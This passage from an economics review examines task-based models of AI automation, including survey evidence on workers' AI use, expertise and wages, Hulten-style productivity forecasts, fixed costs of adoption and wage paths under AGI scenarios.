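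Their method also assumes that every occurrence of a task takes equally long. If the bookkeeper matches the bank statement every working day and files one big tax return a year, the matching gets 260 times the weight. But if matching takes ten minutes and the return takes three days, the ratio of hours is less than two to one. Bouquet and Sheffi tested what happens if all nonroutine tasks take longer than routine ones. Doubling their length leaves the new shares closely related to the old (an R² of 0.86), but making them five times as long lowers the R² to 0.56. This is somewhat reassuring about the broad pattern, but not about any particular job, because O*NET has no data on how long tasks take.

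### What workers say they use AI for

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers directly. In four waves of a national survey between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each employed respondent the ten most important O*NET activities for his or her occupation. Respondents ticked the ones they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. To connect the answers to productivity, the researchers use a simple sum:

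$$\text{productivity gain}=\sum_t \omega_t\,a_t\,g_t$$

Here $\omega_t$ is task $t$'s share of all work, $a_t$ is the fraction of people doing the task who use AI for it, and $g_t$ is how much more productive AI makes them. If a task is 2 per cent of work, half the people doing it use AI and they become 30 per cent more productive, the economy gains 0.3 per cent. Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity uses a similar sum. Because the terms are added together, the gain from one task does not depend on gains in any other, and σ does not affect the result.

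The survey measures $a_t$ well but $\omega_t$ only roughly. It records whether people do a task but not for how long, so the tasks on each worker's list again get equal weight. An activity that fills the bookkeeper's mornings counts the same as one that takes five minutes a month. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that their shares may miss differences in intensity.

By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Use was highest for reading documents to gather technical information and for preparing research reports, at 61 per cent of the workers who do each task. Nobody in the sample used it for driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients. Only about 3 per cent of tasks had a usage rate above 50 per cent, and none reached 70 per cent.

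The broadest version of the 2023 exposure scores accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in AI use across tasks, and the narrowest for 7 per cent. The errors for individual occupations are large. The scores predicted that 54 per cent of receptionists would use AI, but only 8 per cent did. For construction equipment operators they predicted 20 per cent, and the actual figure was 61 per cent. Some occupations in the comparison have as few as 20 respondents, so individual figures may be noisy. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules on confidential data and a lack of technical skills limit clerical workers' use of AI, while people with more autonomy can experiment.

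A more awkward finding for task models is that the task itself explains little of the variation in AI use. In a task model, machines either can or can't do a task, and all firms act accordingly. In the survey, the task accounts for 11 per cent of the variation in whether a person uses AI for it, and the task and the person together account for 44 per cent. Use also seems to spread from task to task. By one estimate, a worker who uses AI for 10 percentage points more of her other tasks is about 5 points more likely to use it for a given task. That estimate assumes that, within broad occupations, keen adopters don't end up with the tasks that suit AI best, which may not hold. Some of this variation will presumably fade as late adopters catch up, so it is weaker evidence against using tasks to think about the long run than about the next few years.

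The survey also shows how hard it is to define a single task. When OpenAI's researchers sorted ChatGPT conversations into O*NET activities, more than 15 per cent went under "Edit written materials or documents". Only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. Many other people edit at work, but O*NET includes their editing in activities such as preparing a report or drafting a contract. Bick and colleagues conclude that chat data may fit a scheme of basic activities better than it fits O*NET's detailed tasks.

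### Are new jobs made of old atoms?

Korinek and Suh divide work much more finely. Their "atomistic" tasks are close to basic functions of the brain, such as recognising the expression on a student's face. No survey lists tasks this small or gives their weights, so Korinek and Suh assume a distribution of tasks in their simulations.

Counting atoms instead of statements can change the automated share enormously. Suppose every O*NET task consists of ten atoms, and machines can do 90 per cent of atoms, scattered at random. Machines can do all ten atoms in only 35 per cent of the tasks ($0.9^{10}$). In the example, the wage is 1.21 if Φ = 0.9 and 2.24 if Φ = 0.35. The right value of Φ depends on whether a firm can hand nine atoms to a machine and leave the tenth to a person at no cost. If it can, as Korinek and Suh assume, a researcher who looks for fully automated O*NET tasks will badly underestimate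 how far automation has gone.

Their claim that innovation creates no new tasks and only recombines old ones also depends on atoms. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson disagree about new occupations, which they say "aren't simply remixes of existing jobs". They point out that US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990, sommeliers before 2010 or data scientists before 2018, and they argue that such jobs involve new domains of expertise. Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller found that new work pays a premium because few people have the expertise for it (summarised in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*).

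These examples don't quite refute Korinek and Suh, who accept that innovation creates new tasks at the level of O*NET. A sommelier smells, remembers, compares and talks, as people always have. But if an atom is as general as "remembering", the claim that the list of atoms is fixed is nearly impossible to disprove, because all human work uses functions that brains already had. The claim also leaves out what the sommelier had to learn. In the basic model any worker can do any human task, so nobody could earn a premium for knowing about wine. New work is therefore stronger evidence against interchangeable workers than against a fixed list of atoms, and Korinek and Suh do allow workers' skills to differ in an extension of the model.

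The claim that new jobs contain only old atoms matters most when machines can do nearly everything, because if they can do every atom, no new job can be safe from them. Well short of that point, the mix of atoms matters more than whether any of them is new, and the mix has clearly changed at the level that databases record. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compared the tasks in the US government's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in O*NET in 2018. It found that 66 per cent of the tasks that disappeared were routine, while 77 per cent of those that appeared were abstract, meaning that they call for reasoning, creativity or dealing with people. Weighted by employment, the figures are 46 and 72 per cent, so even this comparison depends on how one counts, but either way new work was much less routine than the work it replaced. If routine atoms are easier to automate,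 recombination alone would have lowered the share of work that machines of a given ability can do.

### When losing tasks raises pay

*Expertise* also contains a more basic objection to counting tasks. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a great deal of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. Here is what happened to them by 2018, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

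| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks remained. Software took over the accounting clerks' simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left problems that take training to solve. It took over the inventory clerks' skilled work, pricing and record-keeping, and left counting and lifting. More people could then do the inventory job, so employment rose and pay fell. A boom in warehousing might explain the extra inventory clerks, but by itself it should have raised their pay. An alternative explanation is more plausible for the accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson concede that employers may have needed fewer of them once each got more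 done.

In their model, people can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it. Every occupation combines expert tasks with generic ones that anyone can do, and each worker in it must do all the tasks that machines can't. Automation starts with the tasks that need the least expertise and moves up. As long as an occupation keeps some expert tasks, each advance makes its workers more productive and raises their pay. Once the last expert task is automated, anyone can enter the occupation, so employment jumps and pay drops to the level of every other job that needs no expertise.

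Reweighting tasks can't reproduce this pattern. A heavier weight on expert tasks changes how much labour firms want, which normally moves pay and employment in the same direction. Here they move in opposite directions because automation has changed how many people are qualified. Taxi drivers seem to be another case. Their employment rose by 249 per cent between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025). Autor attributes this to technology that made knowing the routes unnecessary.

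Autor and Thompson tested the idea across 303 occupations, using the rarity of words to measure expertise so that they didn't have to judge each task themselves. Specialists coin terms for things they discuss often, so a task description probably describes expert work if many of its words are uncommon in general reading and appear in only a few subjects. The raw measure rated "mop" as a fairly expert word, so they corrected it with a list of words familiar to nine- and ten-year-olds. They then matched the 1977 and 2018 descriptions by meaning to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained.

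Both the number of tasks and their expertise turned out to matter, and for employment they worked against each other:

| Change in an occupation's tasks | Wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise up by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks up by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Relative pay tended to rise in occupations that lost tasks less expert than their average, and to fall in those that lost more expert ones. The number of tasks lost had no statistically clear effect on wages after accounting for expertise, although gaining tasks did raise them. The effect of expertise is modest, explaining about 4 per cent of the variation in wage growth that the other variables leave unexplained.

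Rising pay might cause occupations to gain expertise, rather than the reverse. So Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. This prediction uses nothing that happened after that year. Relative wages rose in occupations predicted to gain expertise and fell by a similar amount in those predicted to lose it. The result for employment is less secure. With all occupations included, the predicted change in expertise had no detectable effect on employment. The effect became clearly negative only after Autor and Thompson dropped four outliers, including telephone operators and lathe operators, whose jobs had almost disappeared. They dropped them because their model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. But those occupations also best fit the older account, in which jobs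 disappear when machines take over their tasks.

These comparisons are between occupations, so they can't show whether automation raised or lowered the average wage. They also give every task in an occupation equal weight, because Autor and Thompson score an occupation by taking the simple average over its listed tasks. If a clerk spends half the day reconciling accounts and the other half on ten small chores, reconciling still gets only one-eleventh of the weight.

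## What follows from each task being infinitely small?

Because each task is infinitely small, the wage changes smoothly as automation proceeds, and calculus gives its rate of change. In many models, the small size of tasks also means that the next task firms automate costs almost the same whether a machine or a worker does it, so automating it saves almost nothing.

### Ten tasks instead of infinitely many

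Take the example economy with ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.5, and suppose that work consists of only ten equal tasks. The formulas stay the same, but the automated share can now only be 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on, and the wage moves in jumps:

| Tasks machines can do | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 1 | 1.23 | 1.54 | 1.97 | 2.55 | 3.31 | 4.16 | 4.66 | 3.70 | 1.21 | 1 |

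Here, automating the ninth task cuts everyone's pay by two-thirds, whereas on the continuum the wage passes through every value between 3.70 and 1.21. Even with two tasks, the wage rises to 3.31 when the first is automated and returns to 1 when the second is, so the rise and fall in wages doesn't depend on tasks being small.

The result at the far end of the table doesn't need a continuum either. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, represents all work as a "large discrete set" and supposes that computers eventually become able to do any of it, given enough computation. Once they do every kind of work in the economy, an hour of labour is worth the computation it saves. With constant returns, output is then proportional to the economy's computing power plus the computing power needed to do its workers' work. This matches $Y=A(K+L)$ in the example economy, with computation in place of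 capital.

If ten tasks are complements and nobody does the tenth, output is zero, but on a continuum, leaving a single task undone doesn't reduce output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) write in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that output can be no larger than that of the weakest task, and add in a footnote that this strictly requires a finite number of tasks. With a finite list, firms may also divide a borderline task between people and machines for a while, which complicates the algebra but leaves the economics much the same.

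### Why the marginal task saves so little

Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, machines and workers both get better at each task over time, at different rates, and firms use whichever is cheaper. As long as productivity and prices change smoothly, firms switch to a machine when it costs the same as the worker. The switch adds the difference between the two costs to total factor productivity (TFP, output per unit of capital and labour combined). That difference is zero, so by this accounting automation itself contributes nothing to growth.

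The gain from automating a task comes after the switch, as the machine gets cheaper. Suppose a worker does a task for £10, and the cost of using a machine, which falls by 10 per cent a year, has just reached £10 too. Switching saves nothing today, but seven years later the machine does the task for £4.78. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, on a given task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. They also calculate that about 87 per cent of the TFP growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did.

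These figures rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms automated each year. The zero follows from the assumptions alone, and partly reflects how gains from automation are counted. Anyone who compares a firm that automated ten years ago with one that didn't will count ten years of improvements in machines as an effect of automation.

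Automating an infinitely small task can still bring a large saving relative to the task's size. In the example economy with half the tasks automated, a worker costs far more than the capital that could replace her. Firms would automate more if the technology existed, and each newly automated task would save most of its cost. The saving falls to zero only when the share of automated tasks reaches 10/11. In his earlier review, Restrepo similarly models automation as the arrival of a machine for tasks that previously had none, and the saving can then be large or small.

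So it matters whether AI becomes competitive at a task gradually or all at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish sudden surges in ability on small sets of tasks from continuous improvement across many. They are testing for both using workers' evaluations of AI on more than 3,000 tasks. Even if ability improves continuously, cost savings could jump when a model becomes just reliable enough to use, if it is already very cheap.

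### Hulten's theorem

If each change is small, a simple rule gives its effect on the whole economy. Economists call it Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten:

$$\text{productivity gain}\approx\text{share of total cost}\times\text{proportional cost saving}$$

The sum that Bick and colleagues use for productivity gains has the same form but weights tasks by their share of work. The rule leaves out how firms respond, such as by moving workers elsewhere. This is valid for a small change because firms that were already minimising their costs gain almost nothing from small adjustments. For the same reason, σ appears in neither formula.

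Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used it to forecast what AI would add to American productivity over ten years. The first draft dates from April 2024. *AI Economics* (2026) lays out the calculation as a product of four numbers, which in that draft were roughly these:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI, weighted by pay | 19.9% |
| Part of that work where AI is worth its cost within ten years | 23% |
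| Labour's share of costs | 57% |
| Saving on labour costs where firms use AI | 27% |

The first two give 4.6 per cent of all work, and the other two give a cost saving of 15.4 per cent. Their product is a gain of 0.71 per cent. Acemoglu thought this was probably too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. After allowing for harder tasks, he put the gain below 0.55 per cent. Tyler Cowen pointed out in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that 0.71 per cent was the total for the decade, or about 0.07 per cent a year. He would have found a gain ten times as large plausible.

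The inputs describe AI as it was in 2022 and 2023. The exposure figure comes from the 2023 scores for language models. The 27 per cent is an average from two early experiments, one on writing and one on customer service. The 23 per cent comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), which estimated the share of pay for visual tasks that would be worth replacing with computer vision at the prices of the time. Acemoglu applied that figure to AI in general.

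Because the rule multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about each one produce huge disagreements about the total. Doubling every input except labour's share of costs raises the ten-year gain from 0.71 to 5.7 per cent. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points *a year*. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reports an estimate between Acemoglu's and theirs, by Alex Arnon and Kent Smetters, who expect AI to affect 10 per cent of US GDP in the short run and 15 per cent over two decades, while savings on labour costs rise from 25 to 40 per cent. With Acemoglu's labour share, those inputs would give a gain of 1.4 per cent in the short run and 3.4 per cent over two decades.

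Early evidence suggests that the lowest forecasts were too low. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he updates as data arrive, that revised aggregate figures were showing signs of productivity gains from AI. Aggregate productivity changes for many reasons, so this doesn't establish how much AI contributed. But the gain of 0.07 per cent a year that Acemoglu forecast would be far too small to notice in such data, so if Imas is right, that forecast was too low.

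*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects to what the calculation leaves out, above all AI's effect on research. Research is a small part of total costs, so a rule based on cost shares gives it little weight, even though a discovery can make many other tasks cheaper for decades. The essay suggests that even a shift towards research that relies more on computation could double productivity growth.

### Why the rule fails for large changes

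Cost shares shift when costs change a lot. In the example economy with half the tasks automated, those tasks account for 9 per cent of costs, so machines that are 1 per cent better add about 0.09 per cent to output. Machines that are a hundred times better at the same tasks raise output by 10 per cent. The rise would be 52 per cent if each per cent of improvement continued to add as much as the first, but the automated tasks become so cheap that their share of costs drops from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the human tasks limit output.

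Something like this seems to have happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in US private business peaked at about 4.3 per cent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power has grown enormously. A forecaster who had assumed the share would stay at its peak would have overestimated the value of each later improvement.

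The simple rule can also underestimate gains. When the cost of a single task falls a long way, firms do more of it and economise on other tasks, a gain that Restrepo's version includes and the simple rule omits. With σ at 0.5, the 15.4 per cent saving in Acemoglu's calculation should count as 16 per cent, which raises his total only from 0.71 to 0.74, so the approximation is not why his estimate is low. But a saving of 99 per cent should count as 180 per cent, so the simple rule omits almost half of the initial gain from a technology that makes tasks nearly free.

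Restrepo's formula still assumes that only a small set of tasks is changing. If firms automate a large part of the economy, wages and the price of capital change too, so savings calculated at the old prices are no longer accurate.

### When a task is too small to automate

Everything so far assumes that a firm can automate a tiny part of its work for a tiny part of the cost. In practice, someone usually has to train or adapt a system, connect it to the firm's data and test it, and that costs about the same whether the firm uses it ten times or ten million times. A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) gives the example of a small bakery considering cameras to check its ingredients. Its five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time on this, so the bakery could save at most around $14,000 a year, much less than a custom system costs.

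Dividing work more finely makes the problem worse. Suppose a firm pays £3 for a person to enter an invoice and £1 for a machine to do it, and adapting the machine costs £2,000. Automation pays for itself after 1,000 invoices. But if the work consists of ten steps, such as finding the date and matching the supplier's name, and each step needs its own £2,000 adaptation, the firm needs 10,000 invoices to break even. With infinitely many steps, it never would. A modeller can avoid this by setting a fixed cost per unit of length on the line of tasks, but must then decide how many separate adaptations a unit of length represents. That requires deciding how big a task is, which the continuum was meant to make unnecessary.

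Fixed costs also rule out constant returns to scale. A firm that doubles its output doesn't have to pay for the adaptation twice, so a large firm may automate a task that a small firm leaves to people, even if both face the same prices and can use the same technology.

In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, a working paper from October 2026, Lashkari, Li and colleagues build these costs into a task model. A machine's advantage over a worker then depends on how cheaply it does the task each time and whether the firm does the task often enough to justify the fixed cost. They apply the model to computer vision, where the fixed cost is training and the marginal cost is inference, the computation needed each time the system processes an image.

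To estimate these costs, they ran an experiment in which they fine-tuned vision models (trained existing models further for particular tasks). The results gave them a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the computation and other inputs it receives. They could then use the formula to calculate how much computation a task needs to keep errors within the limit a firm can tolerate. A language model rated each task's complexity and tolerance for error, according to *AI and Scale* (2025), an earlier draft by Lashkari, Li, Qiu and Thompson. There were 1,920 vision tasks, according to a seminar abstract on OxTalks. The researchers then calibrated the model to American firms' actual use of computer vision in 2023 and let the price of computing fall at its recent rate.

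The model projects that 23 per cent of firms, employing 60 per cent of workers, will use computer vision by 2035. (This 23 per cent is unrelated to the one in Acemoglu's calculation.) These figures imply that the average adopter will have about five times as many workers as the average non-adopter. A firm counts as an adopter even if it automates only a small part of its work, so the 60 per cent is not the share of work that machines will do. Differences in scale explain about 63 per cent of the variation across tasks in AI's advantage over workers. A model with only marginal costs would therefore leave out most of what determines which visual tasks firms automate.

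Labour's share of income follows a U-shape in the projection. Early on, cheaper computing makes it worthwhile to automate more tasks, so machines replace workers and the labour share falls. Later, most of the tasks worth automating have already been automated, and cheaper computing mainly lowers the cost of those tasks. Since tasks are complements, the automated ones then take up a smaller part of total costs and the labour share recovers. This means the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above one and ends below one. It can change because, according to Restrepo's review, the elasticity between labour and capital equals the elasticity between tasks plus a term for the tasks that firms are just about to switch from one to the other, and that term shrinks when few such tasks remain.

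The long-run numbers are less settled than the adoption figures. The adoption projection for 2035 was the same in the March and October 2026 versions, but the seminar abstract projected an 18 per cent rise in output by 2075, compared with 7 per cent in the March draft. Real wages rise throughout in both. That fits the earlier result that wages do better when capital isn't scarce, since the price of computing keeps falling. The projections cover a single technology that applies only to visual tasks, so the recovery of the labour share may not carry over to AI that keeps taking on new kinds of work.

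### Do general-purpose models remove the fixed cost?

The projection covers systems that firms train for particular tasks. General-purpose models spread the cost of training over millions of users, who mostly pay for what they use. If a bookkeeper can photograph a receipt and ask a chatbot to read it, the only setup that task needs is the minute she spends writing the request. This would help small firms most, because they couldn't justify a custom system. *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor*, an earlier thesis, found such systems worthwhile only in the very largest companies, and identified data as the main development cost.

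Firms can also share the cost of adaptation. The MIT brief predicted that "AI-as-a-Service" companies would pool the same task from many customers, so that a hundred bakeries could use one ingredient checker. Developers also reuse each other's work. Kaye, Smith and Thompson followed the 108,074 most downloaded open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) on the platform Hugging Face and documented how developers fine-tune, merge and adapt them. Cloud computing lets firms share hardware too. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes work by Rebekah Dix and coauthors on how renting computers turns a fixed cost into one that varies with use.

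The remaining part is specific to each firm. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that turning a few general systems into the many specialised ones an economy needs will take an enormous amount of costly customisation. In MIT FutureTech's example, a bank that wants to replace its customer service staff with a chatbot has to fine-tune a model on its private data. If only a few customers use the chatbot, the fine-tuning may not be worth the money, even if the AI handles each enquiry more cheaply than a person.

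General-purpose models have probably removed most of the fixed cost where a person checks the result, as the bookkeeper does with her receipt. They have removed less of it where the machine works alone, because the firm must first find out how often it fails and arrange for somebody to deal with the failures. Only tasks the machine does alone count towards Φ, so chatbots can spread quickly while automation, as the model defines it, proceeds slowly. AI that writes software should also lower the cost of the remaining integration work, though it is hard to say by how much.

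Persistent fixed costs may also affect competition. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that high upfront costs and low marginal costs push industries that rely on AI towards concentration. Firms also pay a fixed cost to adopt AI in the model in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), but concentration in that model does not move in a single direction as AI spreads.

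In a continuum model, the number of set-ups matters more than the number of tasks. If the firm with the invoices can pay £2,000 once for a system that handles all ten steps, it again breaks even at 1,000 invoices, however finely an economist divides the work.

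## What happens to wages when only a few tasks are left?

In the example economy, which had only ten units of capital per worker, the wage fell back to its starting level once machines could do ten-elevenths of all tasks. With much more capital, the wage can keep rising as people's share of the tasks shrinks. The last few human tasks can earn people very high wages until machines can do those tasks too.

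### The most that workers can earn

Suppose machines can do a share Φ of tasks and the amount of capital, $K$, grows without limit. In the production function behind the wage formula, the exponent on $K$ is $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$. It is negative when σ is below one, so the capital term shrinks to zero. Automated tasks are then so plentiful that they no longer hold output back. Only the labour term, $(1-\Phi)^{1/\sigma}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$, remains inside the brackets, and output simplifies to $Y=A(1-\Phi)^{1/(\sigma-1)}L$. Since output is now proportional to labour, the wage is

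$$w^*=A(1-\Phi)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

Korinek and Suh show that, for a given Φ, no amount of capital can raise the wage above this level. At that wage, workers receive all output because another unit of capital would not increase output.

If σ = 0.5 and 1 per cent of tasks remain, the ceiling is 10,000 times $A$, which is the wage in an economy with no machines. A factor of 100 comes from workers leaving the other 99 per cent of tasks, so that each remaining task gets 100 times as much labour. Another factor of 100 comes from the abundance of everything else, which makes that labour more valuable. This second factor is smaller when σ is lower. Here are the ceilings as multiples of $A$:

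| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 |
| 10% | 27 | 100 |
| 1% | 720 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 19,300 | 1,000,000 |
| none | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, a unit of labour is worth the same as a unit of capital, so the wage is $A$ however much capital there is.

An actual economy would be well below the ceiling. With σ at 0.5, $A$ at 1 and 1 per cent of tasks left, the wage is 86 when each worker has 1,000 units of capital. Reaching half the ceiling of 10,000 takes about 24,000 units per worker.

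### Two conditions for such a fall

The wage can fall from 10,000 to 1 only if the last human tasks were worth 10,000 beforehand, which requires them to be essential. They are essential in this model because σ is below one, so no amount of other output can make up for them. Some real tasks are not essential. If machines could do everything except carry hotel guests' bags, most guests would carry their own rather than pay a porter thousands of times today's wage. Porters would never earn that much, so they would lose much less once machines could carry bags too.

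Workers must also be able to move into the remaining tasks. Suppose only one worker in a hundred can do them. With unlimited capital, that worker still earns 10,000, but output per person is only 100, because each remaining task gets no more labour than it had before automation. The other 99 compete with machines, and capital is so abundant that they earn almost nothing. Automating the last tasks would raise their wage to $A$, because it would end the shortage that made extra machines worthless. Korinek and Suh find a similar split when they let skills differ, with a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earning more and more while automation devalues most of the labour force.

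*The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, raises a related doubt about single occupations. If machines take over 90 per cent of lawyers' work, the lawyers may have less to do, so that firms need fewer of them. In the model, those lawyers would move to the remaining human tasks elsewhere, at full pay and without retraining.

### A race between automation and saving

So far Φ has been a given number. In their dynamic model, Korinek and Suh let the complexity of the tasks that machines can do grow exponentially, as computing power has. How many tasks this adds each year depends on how complex human tasks are, for which they consider two possibilities.

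If complexity is *unbounded*, some tasks are always too complex for machines. Korinek and Suh assume that the share of tasks more complex than $I$ is $I^{-\lambda}$, so a higher $\lambda$ means fewer very complex tasks. When $I$ grows at rate $g$, machines take over a constant fraction, $\lambda g$, of the remaining tasks each year. If complexity is *bounded*, perhaps because a human brain can only do so much computation, machines eventually reach the most complex task. In this version, the share left to people falls by the same number of percentage points each year until it reaches zero.

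Aghion and colleagues had already studied the case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If that fraction is 1 per cent and σ is 0.5, the wage ceiling rises by 2 per cent a year, and in general it rises by $\lambda g/(1-\sigma)$. This can produce steady growth with a steady labour share. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital, which raises capital's share of income, but machines also become more abundant, which makes their tasks cheaper and lowers that share again. In the long run the two effects cancel, so people can keep about two-thirds of income while their share of tasks falls towards zero. This explanation doesn't need the constant supply of new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo rely on (BBVA OpenMind). It is a version of Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards what Aghion and colleagues call "essential and yet hard to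 improve".

Wages only keep up with the ceiling if capital grows fast enough. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, an economy run almost entirely by machines grows by 18 per cent a year in the long run. Putting those values into their formulas gives three cases:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| up to 9% | twice the automation rate | settles at a constant |
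| 9% to 18% | twice the gap between 18% and the automation rate | falls to zero |
| above 18% | none, and the wage falls to $A$ | falls to zero |

For the middle case, the paper gives a labour share of one, but this must be an error, since output grows faster than wages. Wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks a year. At faster rates, workers crowd into the remaining tasks too quickly for capital growth to compensate.

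The thresholds depend heavily on $A$, which also sets how much a unit of capital produces once machines do everything. Korinek and Suh set $A$ to 0.5, so capital yields half its own value every year. If $A$ were 0.3, the thresholds would be 4 and 8 per cent instead of 9 and 18.

All four simulated scenarios start with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks. The 5-year and 20-year figures come from the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for when AI would be able to do everything people can.

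| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | shrink by 1% a year | output and wages grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | none after 20 years | wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | none after 5 years | wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many go quickly, but a long tail remains | wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

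In the two AGI scenarios, machines take over a fixed percentage of all tasks each year, which is a growing share of the tasks that remain. With full automation in 20 years, they take over about 2 percentage points a year, which is 5 per cent of the remaining tasks at first and 20 per cent once only a tenth of all tasks remain. With full automation in 5 years, the share is 20 per cent from the start. The wage begins at about 1.4 and ends at 0.5, a loss of almost two-thirds, while output growth climbs to 18 per cent a year.

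More saving can delay the fall and make it steeper, but can't prevent it. Suppose savers always supplied enough capital to keep its return at 14 per cent, the lowest they accept in the model. The wage would be 27 times $A$ with a tenth of tasks left and about 2,270 times $A$ with a hundredth left, but would still drop to $A$ once no tasks were left.

The optimistic scenario is also fragile. If a fixed resource such as land or minerals receives 10 per cent of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. The resource limits how much capital is worth building, so automation eventually outpaces the growth of capital, even though there are always tasks that machines can't do. This version of the model leaves out technical progress that would get more output from the same resource.

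### Why weak links slow growth

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, lower than in most of the models so far. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower than those estimates because they also include the effect of firms switching tasks from workers to machines.

To show how much this matters, they suppose that machines become infinitely productive at one part of today's work. If that part receives a share $s$ of income, output rises by a factor of

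$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so making it infinitely productive would add less than 1 per cent to GDP. If cognitive labour earns a third of GDP, making all of it infinitely productive would add a little under a fifth.

These gains are small partly because nobody changes jobs in the calculation. Suppose instead that the displaced cognitive workers double the amount of labour in the remaining human tasks, while capital's contribution stays the same. If cognitive labour, other labour and capital each start with a third of income, the gain rises from 19 to 48 per cent. In this example, the workers' ability to move to other tasks therefore matters more than the machines' infinite productivity.

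Their full model adds research, which also consists of tasks that machines can take over. Automation speeds up the discovery of ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti fit the model to their estimates of past automation, in which the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They run it in two ways:

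| | Machines' yearly improvement over people's | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues the pattern of private business | 3.6 points | growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above trend |
| AI makes the whole economy like the computer industry | 9.5 points | growth is near 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people |

The 3.6 points in the first row depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of when firms automated each task. If firms automated tasks at half the estimated pace, the lower bound on machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

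Critics mostly object to the pace of automation or the strength of the bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in 2040 at 30 per cent or more because it assumes automation will come earlier than Jones expects. An earlier date is compatible with weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks, but how long that takes is a separate question that a model fitted to the past seventy years can't settle.

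### Paying people what their replacement would cost

Restrepo assumes that computers eventually become able to do any work and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two types. *Bottleneck* work has to expand for output to grow forever, and if it doesn't, it becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. *Supplementary* work doesn't have to expand for output to keep growing. It includes crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, and probably the hotel porter's work too.

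A CES production function rules out supplementary work because, even with σ above one, a fixed amount of any task keeps becoming more valuable as total output grows. All the other models in this section use a CES function, which builds in the assumption that the last human tasks will be highly valued for as long as only people can do them.

In Restrepo's economy, computers end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did one kind, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the work would become so valuable that firms would use computers for it as well. After that, people who do bottleneck work earn the value of the computation they save. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 50 units of computing, she earns for that hour what those 50 units could produce elsewhere. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them,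 since otherwise firms would use computers instead.

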